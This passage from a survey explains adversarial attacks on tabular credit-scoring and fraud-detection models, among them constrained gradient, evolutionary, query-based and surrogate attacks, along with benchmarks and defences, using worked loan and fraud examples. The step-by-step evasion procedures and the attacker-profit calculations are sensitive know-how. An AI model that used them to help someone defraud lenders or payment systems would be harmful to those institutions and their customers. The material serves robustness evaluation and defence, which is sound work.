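4. Adjust δ by gradient descent to reduce λ times this lead (or zero, if the true label is no longer ahead) plus the squared length of δ.
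5. Repeat until δ hardly changes, then decode the final vector.

An optional margin κ pushes the record further past the boundary. For each categorical feature, the decoder outputs a probability per category and the attack keeps the most likely one, so the result never contains a fractional value such as "70% employed". The decoder has learned which values go together, so a record given a higher income may also get a larger loan.

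He and colleagues also introduce the In-Distribution Success Rate, which measures the share of adversarial examples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the input data. Across six datasets and three types of model, they report that their method produced far fewer outliers and performed more consistently than attacks on the columns themselves or autoencoder attacks adapted from images. They found that the method depends heavily on how well the autoencoder reconstructs records and works best with plenty of training data.

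This dependence matters to a real applicant. A decoder rarely reproduces a record exactly, so some entries can change even when δ = 0. The penalty applies to the length of δ, not to the number of entries that change, and nothing in the objective prevents fixed attributes from changing. The result might be a plausible record of somebody else, with a different age and credit history. An outlier detector could miss this, but a loan officer who compared the record with the applicant's passport would notice the wrong age.

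### A penalty for unrealistic changes

AURORA, a tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, handles unrealistic records differently. It runs several attacks on a model and gives less weight to attacks that move records too far. The distance D combines the l2 norm over the numerical columns with the number of one-hot entries that differ. The threshold is

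T = 2C + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features,

where C is the number of categorical features. The factor 2 is there because switching a category changes two entries, from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Up to T, a success counts in full. Between T and 2T, its weight falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and beyond that it shrinks towards zero. Invalid categories add a further penalty to the distance once it exceeds T.

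A median measures position on a scale, not spread, so T depends on where the scale's zero is. The next table shows this for the applicant's three features, assuming medians of €33,000, €9,000 and 5.5 years. It compares her modest lies with a claim of fifty extra years at her address.

| Scaling | Threshold T | Weight of the modest lies | Weight of fifty extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros and years | 42,005.5 | 1 | 1 |
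| Thousands of euros and years | 47.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviations from the median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When amounts are measured in euros, the absurd claim counts in full. If the columns are centred on their medians, a common way to scale skewed data, no successful attack counts, so any model looks perfectly robust. This also breaks one of AURORA's design rules, that an adjusted result must stay above zero whenever the original is. Silva and colleagues describe the medians as normalised but don't name the scaling method.

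Their case study, a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions, avoids this problem because two of its four features are categorical and contribute 4 of the threshold's 4.02 to 4.07. But such a threshold allows large categorical changes. The version of the HopSkipJump attack that produces valid categories had a typical distance of 4.0, enough to replace both the protocol and the connection state, and received no penalty. For German Credit, which has 13 categorical features, T would be at least 26, so an applicant could replace all 13 entries without penalty.

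The tool does catch gross errors. The original HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. After the adjustment, its success rate fell to 0.12%, while the rate for the version with valid categories stayed at 42.9%.

AURORA converts the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, based on the strongest attack for each goal. The model scored 73 against the original attacks and 13 against attacks suited to tables. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests with unsuitable attacks may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

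### Cost and gain instead of visibility

All these measures assume that an attacker wants a small or inconspicuous change. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* rejects that assumption for tables and measures a change by its cost to the attacker, c(x, x′), instead of its size. This cost can be in dollars. For example, nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, but the switch costs a fraudster something. The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

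The researchers define two kinds of attacker. A **cost-bounded** attacker has a fixed budget ε and accepts any feasible record that reverses the decision with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. A **utility-bounded** attacker also considers the gain g and proceeds only if the profit g − c(x, x′) is at least a margin τ. If the gain from a record is fixed, this attacker's budget is g − τ, which grows with the value of the record.

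Suppose it costs $30 to disguise a $20 purchase and $50 to disguise a $2,000 one. An attacker with a fixed budget of $30 disguises the $20 purchase and loses $10. A utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0 skips that purchase and makes $1,950 on the other.

Their attack changes one feature at a time and needs only the classifier's scores. At each step, it picks the change that raises the score most per dollar. If a new email domain adds 0.1 for $2 and a new device adds 0.2 for $10, it starts with the email domain. It stops when the decision flips or no affordable change remains. On TabNet, a neural network for tables, the attacks found by this greedy search cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. The search also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD that weights each change by its price, an adaptation of LowProFool's weighted norm.

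On the IEEE-CIS payments data, the researchers let the attacker change the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack reversed 45% of decisions with a budget of $10 and 68% with no limit. Against TabNet, it succeeded almost every time and earned an average profit of about $125. These profits depend on the prices the researchers set for the changes. The researchers also treated the features as independent of one another.

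### Training against a budget

The same paper adapts adversarial training to these attackers. In each round, an attack looks for the most damaging version of each training record that the attacker can afford, and the model then learns to classify those versions correctly. The greedy search can take seconds per record, which is too slow for training, so the paper relaxes the problem into one that PGD can solve.

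- For a categorical feature, they allow fractional one-hot values and charge half the l1 distance times the price of the cheapest switch. If that switch costs $2, a complete change of category costs $2 and a halfway change costs $1.
- For a numerical feature, they charge a fixed price per unit, with separate prices for increases and decreases.

The relaxed set contains every record the real attacker could afford, plus impossible ones, such as one with half an iPhone, so the model trains against a somewhat stronger attacker. To defend against a utility-bounded attacker, the training gives each record its own budget of g − τ, which protects valuable transactions most.

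A simple alternative is to delete every feature that the attacker can change. This blocks the attack completely, so a trained defence is only worth using if it is more accurate than a model without those features. On a dataset of Twitter bots, deletion reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, and the researchers saw no room for a better defence. On IEEE-CIS, deletion reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

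Training against attackers with a $30 budget on IEEE-CIS reached only 66% accuracy, worse than deletion. Training against attackers who insist on a profit of at least $500 kept accuracy at 75% but left smaller frauds profitable. On home-loan applications, a very loose profit margin of one million lowered the attack's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

Defenders may also misjudge the attacker. On the home-loan data, training against attackers with a fixed budget barely helped against utility-bounded attackers, and one model trained this way increased their profit. Training against utility-bounded attackers improved robustness against both kinds of attacker, so the researchers recommend it when the attacker's aim is unknown. The defender still has to estimate the gains and a lower bound on the prices.

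### The price of being caught

A reviewer can also cost the attacker money. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection. If p is the probability that the bank catches the fraud and L is the penalty in that case, the attacker's expected profit is

(1 − p) × g − c − p × L.

If a fraud is worth $2,000 and failure carries a $500 penalty, a disguise that costs $5 and fails 40% of the time yields an expected $995, whereas one that costs $10 and fails 5% of the time yields $1,865. The attacker should therefore pay the extra $5. This model gives imperceptibility a monetary value instead of making it a requirement. That value is small at a bank that sends only suspicious cases to a person, because a successful attack is then very unlikely to be noticed.

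None of the measures above provides p. "Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data", TabAttackBench and AURORA all score records by formula, and only the first adds the researchers' own reading of selected cases. None of the three includes a test of whether reviewers can tell altered records from genuine ones. Such a test would give loan officers or fraud analysts a mix of both, with their usual documents and time limits, and count the altered records they catch and the genuine ones they wrongly flag. The results could show which formulas, if any, predict what people notice.

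## Do attacks still succeed when records must obey the rules of real data?

A simple validity check can reject any altered record that breaks a domain constraint. Attacks designed for images nearly always produce such records when run on loan data. Attacks that account for these constraints can still reverse many decisions, but how many depends on which features the attacker controls.

### Four kinds of rule

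*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small formal language for domain constraints. Most rules in loan data belong to one of four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | How a gradient attack breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | The number of accounts is a whole number and at least 0 | It adds 0.3 of an account |
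| One-hot categories | The term is either 36 or 60 months | It makes the term 90% "36 months" and 10% "60 months" |
| Immutable features | An applicant cannot edit a credit-bureau entry | It changes every column |
| Relations between columns | Nobody has more open accounts than accounts in total | It raises the first number and lowers the second |

An attack can follow the first three kinds of rule by treating each feature separately. It rounds integer features, clips values to their range, keeps only the largest entry in each one-hot block and leaves immutable features alone. Silva and colleagues build such repairs into AURORA's constrained attacks. Relations between columns are harder to satisfy, because correcting one column can break another rule or undo the attack.

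Simonetto and colleagues prepared a version of the Lending Club data with 47 features after encoding. They treated 19 features as immutable because the lender controls them, and found ten relations between columns, seven of them non-linear. Many studies enforce only some of these kinds of constraints. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), for example, restricts its attacks on peer-to-peer loan applications to mutable features, but acknowledges that these attacks do not fully encode the other feasibility rules or the lender's verification process.

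### The instalment formula

One of the non-linear rules in Lending Club determines the monthly instalment:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^T ÷ ((1 + r)^T − 1),

where L is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and T the term in months. Suppose an applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, so r = 0.01. Then (1 + r)^T is about 1.430769, and the instalment is

10,000 × 0.01430769 ÷ 0.430769 ≈ $332.14.

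Suppose the model is more likely to accept smaller loans, and an attack reduces the amount to $9,000 without changing anything else. The formula now gives an instalment of $298.93, but the record still contains $332.14. The recorded instalment would be correct only at an interest rate of about 19.5%, and the listed rate is 12%, so no real loan has this combination of values.

The attacker can make the record feasible by lowering the instalment as well. In practice the lender's software would do this, since it calculates the instalment from the amount the applicant chooses. But an attack such as FGSM ignores the link between the two columns, so its records satisfy the formula only by coincidence.

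### Penalties and evolutionary search

Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

- For a rule a ≤ b, the penalty is a − b if a is larger, and otherwise 0. Twelve open accounts out of ten in total give a penalty of 2.
- For a = b, it is the absolute difference. The impossible loan above gets 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21, before any scaling.
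- For a value that must come from a list, it is the distance to the nearest entry.
- If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up. If either is enough, the smaller penalty counts.

The first attack, C-PGD, is a version of PGD that maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of the penalties for breaking the rules. It uses gradients for the differentiable rules and repairs the record after each step to satisfy the others.

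The second attack, MOEVA, uses evolutionary search and needs only the classifier's scores and the list of rules:

1. Fill a population with copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule.
2. Create new records by combining blocks of features from two existing ones.
3. Randomly change some of their mutable features, within the permitted types and ranges.
4. Give each record three values, all of which should be low: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty.
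5. Keep the records that no other record beats on all three values together, and fill any remaining places with a varied selection of the next best.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of generations.

MOEVA keeps the three goals separate, so it can retain both a feasible record that does not yet fool the model and an infeasible one that does, and combine them later. C-PGD maximises a single sum, in which a gain in loss can outweigh a broken rule.

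The researchers tested the attacks on a neural network, using 4,000 risky Lending Club applications. They scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and limited the l2 norm of the change to 0.2, so no feature could move by more than a fifth of its range. This also ruled out any change of category.

| Attack | Obeys the rules | Reverses the decision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| PGD followed by a solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
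| C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | **97.5%** |

In the second row, a mathematical solver looked for a feasible record close to the one from PGD. It usually found none within the permitted distance, and the few it found no longer fooled the model. If these data had been tested with PGD alone, the network would have looked safe from feasible attacks, but MOEVA reversed almost every decision.

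The length of the search also affects whether an attack succeeds. On network-traffic data with 360 relations between columns, C-PGD never succeeded. MOEVA succeeded for 12.9% of records after 100 generations, and for all of them after 1,000. A model that resists a short search may therefore fail against a longer one.

### CAPGD and CAA

MOEVA is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, returned to the gradient method. They suspected that C-PGD failed because its step size followed a fixed schedule, because it did not check the rules between steps and because it always started from the original record. Their improved version, CAPGD, works as follows:

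1. Run the attack twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the permitted distance.
2. Take a step that increases the loss minus the penalties, and return to the permitted distance if necessary.
3. Combine 75% of this step with 25% of the previous movement. This momentum helps the search past small obstacles.
4. Wherever a rule has the form "feature = formula", overwrite the feature with the formula's result. If the loan amount has changed, this step corrects the instalment.
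5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps were improvements, or if the best result has stopped improving.
6. After ten iterations, return the best record found.

CAA first runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA only on those where CAPGD found no feasible way to reverse the model's prediction.

The table covers five neural networks designed for tabular data. It gives the share of bad Lending Club loans that each model still recognised after the attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. An infeasible record counts as a failed attack.

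| Model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | **7.9%** |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | **0.0%** |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | **2.4%** |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | **53.6%** |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | **0.4%** |

Across the four datasets, CAA was the strongest attack or tied for strongest in 19 of 20 cases. It was up to five times faster than MOEVA. For the RLN model in the table, it took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA.

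Correcting the formulas after each step matters most for loans. Under CAPGD, TabNet still recognised 30.4% of the bad loans without this correction and 6.3% with it. Omitting the correction made no clear difference on the phishing and hospital datasets.

The comparison also included LowProFool, the attack that hides changes in features reviewers rarely check. Across all datasets and models, LowProFool produced feasible reversals for only 3 records and C-PGD for 132. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 others. LowProFool was not built to follow rules between columns, but its settings may also have contributed to its low count. The researchers used λ = 8.5, whereas in the earlier worked example any λ above 2.1 made the search settle on a rejected record. C-PGD ran for only ten iterations, compared with 1,000 in the 2021 experiment, but CAPGD also ran for only ten.

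All these penalty methods add up violations with fixed weights. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) introduces adjustable weights, called Lagrange multipliers, for finer control over how strictly the attack enforces each rule. The paper's main algorithm looks for a single perturbation that works on many records. Its test data include loan applications.

### Rules learned from the data

Somebody has to write down the rules for the attacks above, and an outsider may not know them all. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, extract them from a sample of records instead. Their white-box attack has three stages:

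1. **Mining.** An algorithm searches the training data for denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons between two records that almost never occur. A rule may have exceptions in up to 1% of cases, so that a few faulty entries do not hide it.
2. **Attack.** A version of PGD called TabPGD scales its steps to each feature's range, rounds whole numbers and switches categories only as a whole. It can change a numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range. After each successful run, the method freezes the feature that contributed least and tries again, so that the final record differs in as few features as possible.
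3. **Repair.** If the result breaks a mined rule, a solver looks for values that satisfy all the rules. It may adjust up to half of the features, but the method searches for the smallest number that is enough.

The solver ignores the classifier, so a repair can undo the attack, as it did for PGD in the 2021 experiment. Adjusting only a few features makes this less likely.

In Ben-Tov and colleagues' setup, each comparison within a rule involves a single feature. Such rules could not express the instalment formula, but they could capture part of it. For example, if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller one should never have the higher instalment. If the sample contains a $9,500 loan at 12% over 36 months, with an instalment of $315.54, this rule would reject the altered $9,000 loan with its instalment of $332.14. It would still accept an incorrect instalment of $310 unless the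 sample contained a closer match.

Mined rules can be too strict as well as too lenient. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both problems on the Bank Marketing dataset by counting how many genuine records the rules accepted and how many deliberately broken ones they rejected. To break a record, the researchers violated one of four rules that earlier researchers had derived by hand.

| Mined rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
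|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000 as the best compromise. Even this set would reject about one in eight genuine customers and accept a quarter of the broken records. A "feasible" record in their experiments therefore satisfies the mined rules but may still be impossible in reality.

By this standard, CaFA produced more feasible reversals against standard neural networks than PGD, C-PGD or MOEVA on all three datasets, none of which concerned loan decisions. It typically changed between 15% and 30% of the features. Another experiment tested a claim by Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues that obeying the rules makes attacks much less successful. Using an older type of mined rule on phishing data, their attacks had succeeded in at most 60% of cases. With the same type of rule, CaFA reached 87.6%, and even ordinary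 PGD reached 67.1% with better settings. The rules therefore protected the model less than the earlier attacks had suggested.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether their adversarial records could correspond to real websites. They took 11 real phishing websites that their model had detected, ran the attack on each site's features, and tried to rebuild the site by hand to match the result. This worked for up to six of the 11 sites (55%), and the rebuilt pages looked the same as before. In this test, the mined rules did no better than simply limiting the number of changed features, because the mining algorithm had missed subtle relations, such as those between different types of links on a page.

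### FraudBench: one attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to hold the attack constant and vary how the test treats the rules, whereas the studies above compare different attacks. They used Lending Club, IEEE-CIS, the European card-fraud data and Sparkov, which contains about 1.3 million simulated card transactions, 0.6% of them fraudulent. The models were a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression.

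The main experiment attacked the neural network with CAPGD, which could change each processed feature by at most 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. It followed four protocols:

- **Unconstrained.** The attack ignores all the rules.
- **Filtering.** The attack is the same, but a checker afterwards removes every infeasible record.
- **Projection.** The attack repairs the record after every step. On Lending Club, it recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it restores a single valid category in each one-hot block.
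- **Projection with a mutability mask.** The attack also leaves every feature unchanged that the attacker could not control.

Each cell in the table gives the PR-AUC, with the number of feasible reversals in brackets. Both are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtering | Projection | Projection with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
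| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
| European card fraud | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | – | – |

The European data have no meaningful rules between columns, so they serve as a control, and filtering makes no difference there. On the other three datasets, filtering restores the PR-AUC almost exactly to its pre-attack value. On IEEE-CIS, no altered record was feasible, yet the score after filtering is 0.433, which suggests that the benchmark restores the original record whenever it rejects an altered one. A high score after filtering therefore means only that this attack produces invalid records, not that the model would withstand a better attack.

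On Lending Club, the unconstrained attack reversed thousands of decisions, but only about 0.1% of these reversals were feasible. Projection raised the feasible share to 73% of an implied total of about 2,830 reversals. The mask raised it to 100%, with almost the same total (2,832.3). Projection probably left some reversals infeasible because it corrects the instalment but does not enforce every other rule, such as the one about open and total accounts. The mask freezes the credit-bureau columns, so they keep their original, consistent values. This did not reduce the number of reversals, because the features a borrower can influence, such as income, loan amount and purpose, are enough to change this model's decisions.

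On IEEE-CIS, the mask has the opposite effect. Projection alone gives about 198 reversals, of which 93.7 are feasible. With the mask, only 4.3 reversals remain, all feasible, and the PR-AUC recovers to 0.412. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the predictive information is in features the attacker cannot edit, such as internal risk features.

The figure of 4.3 probably understates the danger, because a budget of 0.1 is too small to change any category, just as 0.3 was for FGSM and PGD on the census data. The previous section's cost-based attack could change categories, and it reversed 45% of decisions on the same dataset with a budget of $10. The models differed, but fraudsters can clearly gain a lot from changing categories.

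The count of 2,832.3 is about one in ten of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. But FraudBench counts any change in the predicted label as a reversal, which can include good borrowers whom the model now rejects. Some approvals may also be deserved, because an applicant who asks for $9,000 instead of $10,000 has not lied, and the smaller loan may be safer.

### Rankings and defences

Zeng and colleagues compared the three types of model using Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The table shows the PR-AUC after the attack, with the best model in bold.

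| Dataset | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| | Filtering | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| | Filtering | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 |
| | Filtering | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks best and XGBoost worst under the unconstrained attack, but filtering the records reverses their positions. Filtering returns the neural network's scores almost to their values without an attack, so the second ranking largely reflects which model is best on ordinary data. The researchers did not run Square Attack with projection or a mask, so neither ranking shows which model best resists an attacker whose records must obey the rules of real data.

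The choice of attack can matter even more. On the European card-fraud data, XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC under Square Attack, at 0.774, but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted labels.

FraudBench also tested two defences for the neural network and compared them with the ensemble. The values below are for attacks constrained by projection with a mask, except on the European data, where the attack was unconstrained.

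| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | **0.316** | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | **0.453** | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | **0.577** | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European card fraud | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | **0.794** |

Adversarial training worked best on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the adversarially trained model scored as well under attack as the undefended model did on unaltered loans. The second defence clips numerical values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it can hardly stop an attack that moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. It also alters genuine extreme values, which may explain why three of the four results are worse than with no defence. The ensemble's score on IEEE-CIS is puzzling, because the attack with a mask reduced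 it to 0.030 while Square Attack without rules left it at 0.063.

The results for the European data are too uncertain to favour any defence. The researchers used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample, which leaves about ten frauds in the European test set. Across three seeds, the undefended model's PR-AUC under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for such rare frauds, and that their budget is a standardised stress test, not an estimate of what an attack would cost. Changing the stated income by a tenth of a standard deviation may cost nothing, while the same change in another column may require forged documents. They leave a broader comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work. Since MOEVA reversed many decisions that gradient attacks could not, a longer search within the same budget might find more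 feasible reversals than FraudBench counted.

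## Which kinds of model can be fooled, and with how much access?

FGSM, PGD and CAPGD all follow a gradient, which only works if the model's score changes gradually with the record. Many credit and fraud teams use tree ensembles such as XGBoost, whose score stays flat and then jumps, so an attacker has to find the jumps another way. An attacker with full access can search the trees themselves. Without full access, an attacker can query the model or attack a smooth imitation of it.

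### Three trees that vote

Suppose three decision trees with one split each vote on loan applications, and the majority decides. The first votes to accept if the applicant's income is above €30,000, the second if she is older than 25, and the third if she has made fewer than 3 credit enquiries. If an applicant has an income of €29,500, is 24 years old and has made 2 enquiries, only the third tree votes to accept, so the model rejects her by two votes to one.

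If she reports an income of 29.6 or 29.9, or slightly changes her other entries, no tree changes its vote. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere around her record, and FGSM would leave the record unchanged. But if she overstates her income by €600, to 30.1, the first tree changes its vote and the model accepts her.

The three thresholds divide all possible records into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 boxes, and the score is constant within each. The model accepts four of them, and the attacker wants to reach the nearest of those four. An attacker can check eight boxes by hand, but 100 trees with 8 leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible because their leaves contradict each other, but far too many remain to check one by one.

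### An exact search for the smallest change

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned this search into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the three trees, it works as follows:

1. Give each split a variable that is 1 if its tree votes to accept and 0 otherwise: a for income, b for age and c for enquiries. The original record has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1.
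2. Write the desired decision as a constraint: a + b + c ≥ 2.
3. Add constraints that keep the splits consistent. If a fourth tree split income at 40, for example, no record could be above 40 without also being above 30. In deeper trees, every record must end in exactly one leaf per tree.
4. Express the size of the change through the same variables. If €1,000, one year and one enquiry all count as 1, the size is 0.5a + b + (1 − c), plus the tiny amount needed to pass a threshold.
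5. Let a solver find the values that make this sum smallest.

Changing only the income vote gives an objective value of 0.5, changing only the age vote gives 1, and every other successful combination gives a higher value. The solver can discard a whole group of combinations without checking each one, once it has proved that none has a lower value than the best solution so far.

The method can also prove that no attack exists, which a failed run of PGD or MOEVA cannot do. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that if the solver finds the program infeasible, no change to that record can produce an adversarial example. Suppose the bank takes income and age from official registers, so that a and b must stay at 0. The sum of the votes is then at most 1, so nothing the applicant writes about her enquiries will get her the loan.

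The objective can be any linear function, so an attacker could minimise the cost in dollars or the reviewer-weighted l1 norm of the changes. The constraints must also be linear, so they can express a rule such as "no more open accounts than accounts in total" but not the instalment formula.

Kantchelian and colleagues found that boosted trees and random forests trained to recognise handwritten digits were both extremely susceptible to such attacks. They also developed a faster search for large ensembles, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The search uses finite differences, which measure how much the score changes when a feature moves by a definite amount, so it can detect jumps that a gradient misses. Training on the altered records can also make trees harder to fool.

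### Attacks that only send queries

The exact search requires a complete list of the splits, which a bank is unlikely to publish. An outsider can still submit records and observe the results. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical output, from decision-based attacks, which use only the label.

The **boundary attack** is decision-based. It starts from a record that the model already accepts and moves it towards the applicant's own:

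1. Choose any accepted record, however different it is from the original.
2. Take a small random step sideways, at about the same distance from the original.
3. Take a small step towards the original and submit the result.
4. Keep the new record if the model accepts it. Otherwise, go back and try another direction.
5. Repeat until the record hardly gets any closer.

**HopSkipJump** also needs only labels, but it chooses its directions more carefully:

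1. Start from an accepted record and repeatedly halve the gap between it and the original to find the decision boundary.
2. From the boundary, submit many copies with small random changes. Add up the changes that lead to acceptance and subtract those that lead to rejection. The result points roughly towards the accepted side.
3. Take a step in that direction, then halve the gap to the original again.
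4. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out.

In the example, the attacker might start from (40, 24, 2). The model accepts the first four midpoints, whose incomes fall from 34.75 to 30.16, and rejects the fifth, at 29.83. After five queries, the attacker knows the threshold to within €330.

**Zeroth-order optimisation** (ZOO) is score-based. To estimate each entry of the gradient, it submits one record with the feature raised by h and one with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between their scores by 2h. It then adjusts a few features at a time to reduce the squared distance from the original plus a weighted loss that measures how far the attack is from success. If h is €100 in the example, both records get one vote and the estimate is zero. If h is €600, the higher income gets two votes and the lower income one, so the estimate shows that raising the income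 helps. On trees, h must therefore be large enough to reach a threshold.

Estimating a model's gradient can take many queries. German Credit has 61 columns after one-hot encoding, so one full gradient estimate would take 122 queries, and no applicant can submit 122 loan applications unnoticed. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that services may limit queries or block suspicious query patterns. Yet 24 of the 53 papers in their review do not mention efficiency, and those that measure it mostly report running time instead of the number of queries.

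### Adapting the attacks to rare fraud

Cartella and colleagues ran these three attacks on XGBoost in 2021. As described earlier, none of them succeeded until the researchers corrected the threshold.

Fraud is rare, and a model trained on few examples of it tends to give low risk scores, so operators set the threshold well below 0.5. In the German Credit experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.192 raised the share of risky applications caught in the validation data from 38.1% to 95.2%. But it also caused more false alarms, and the share of rejected applications that were really risky fell from 66.6% to 42.6%.

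An application with a risk score of 0.275 shows how this affected ZOO. The standard loss is

max(ln(risk) − ln(1 − risk), 0),

which is zero for every score up to 0.5. ZOO therefore treated the application as accepted and had no reason to change it, although the bank's model rejected it. Cartella and colleagues replaced the loss with

max(risk − threshold, 0),

which is 0.275 − 0.192 = 0.083 for this application and reaches zero only when the model really accepts it.

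Even with the right threshold, 87.0% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, compared with 47.6% for the boundary attack and 1.6% for ZOO. The researchers therefore rounded or clipped each value to its proper type after every step.

The test did not enforce relations between columns, but later work suggests that trees remain easy to fool even when such constraints apply. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked XGBoost on Lending Club with CAA, which requires every altered record to satisfy the domain constraints. The share of bad loans that the model recognised fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. CAA combines a gradient attack, CAPGD, with an evolutionary one, MOEVA. Only MOEVA could work here, because XGBoost does not provide the gradient that CAPGD needs.

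### Attacks through a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by training a surrogate. In the three-tree example, a surrogate might replace each sudden vote with a smooth S-shaped curve centred on the same threshold. At an income of 29.5, the first curve could have a value of 0.38 and rise by about 0.24 per €1,000. The gradient is no longer zero, and the attacker can see from it that they should raise the income.

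In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues attacked XGBoost and several newer models. For each target, they trained a small neural network to reproduce the probabilities the target returned, ran 50 steps of PGD on that network and submitted the altered records to the target.

The surrogates matched their targets' decisions on 98% to 99% of unaltered records. The researchers also added random noise within the same limits, to check that the attack did more than disturb the data. The attack reversed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct decisions on one of the two network traffic datasets at the largest permitted change, while noise reversed 26.1%.

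A surrogate's threshold may be slightly wrong. If it accepts incomes above 29.8 and the target requires more than 30, an altered income of 29.9 fools only the surrogate. Attackers can allow for this by going further past the surrogate's boundary, as Cartella and colleagues suggested after their test on a commercial fraud system.

Djilani and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between nine models on Lending Club by running CAA on one model and submitting the altered records to the others. For some of these pairs, the table shows the share of bad loans that the target model still classified as bad. Where source and target are the same, the attack was direct. RLN, VIME and STG are neural networks for tabular data, and the last two columns show foundation models, which the next part explains.

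| Source of the attack | Random forest | XGBoost | STG | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% | 63.8% | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | **10.3%** | 63.8% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% | 63.7% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| VIME | **6.5%** | **10.2%** | 62.1% | 9.9% | **8.8%** |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | **52.6%** | 52.1% | 52.2% |
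| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% | 65.0% | **9.2%** | 22.7% |

The random forest looks fairly robust under the direct attack, at 27.5%, but records designed to fool VIME reduce this to 6.5%. The evolutionary search used in the direct attack therefore missed many of the records that fool the forest. A direct attack on a tree ensemble can be weaker than a gradient attack on a neural network that imitates it or learned the same task, so tests of a tree ensemble should include both.

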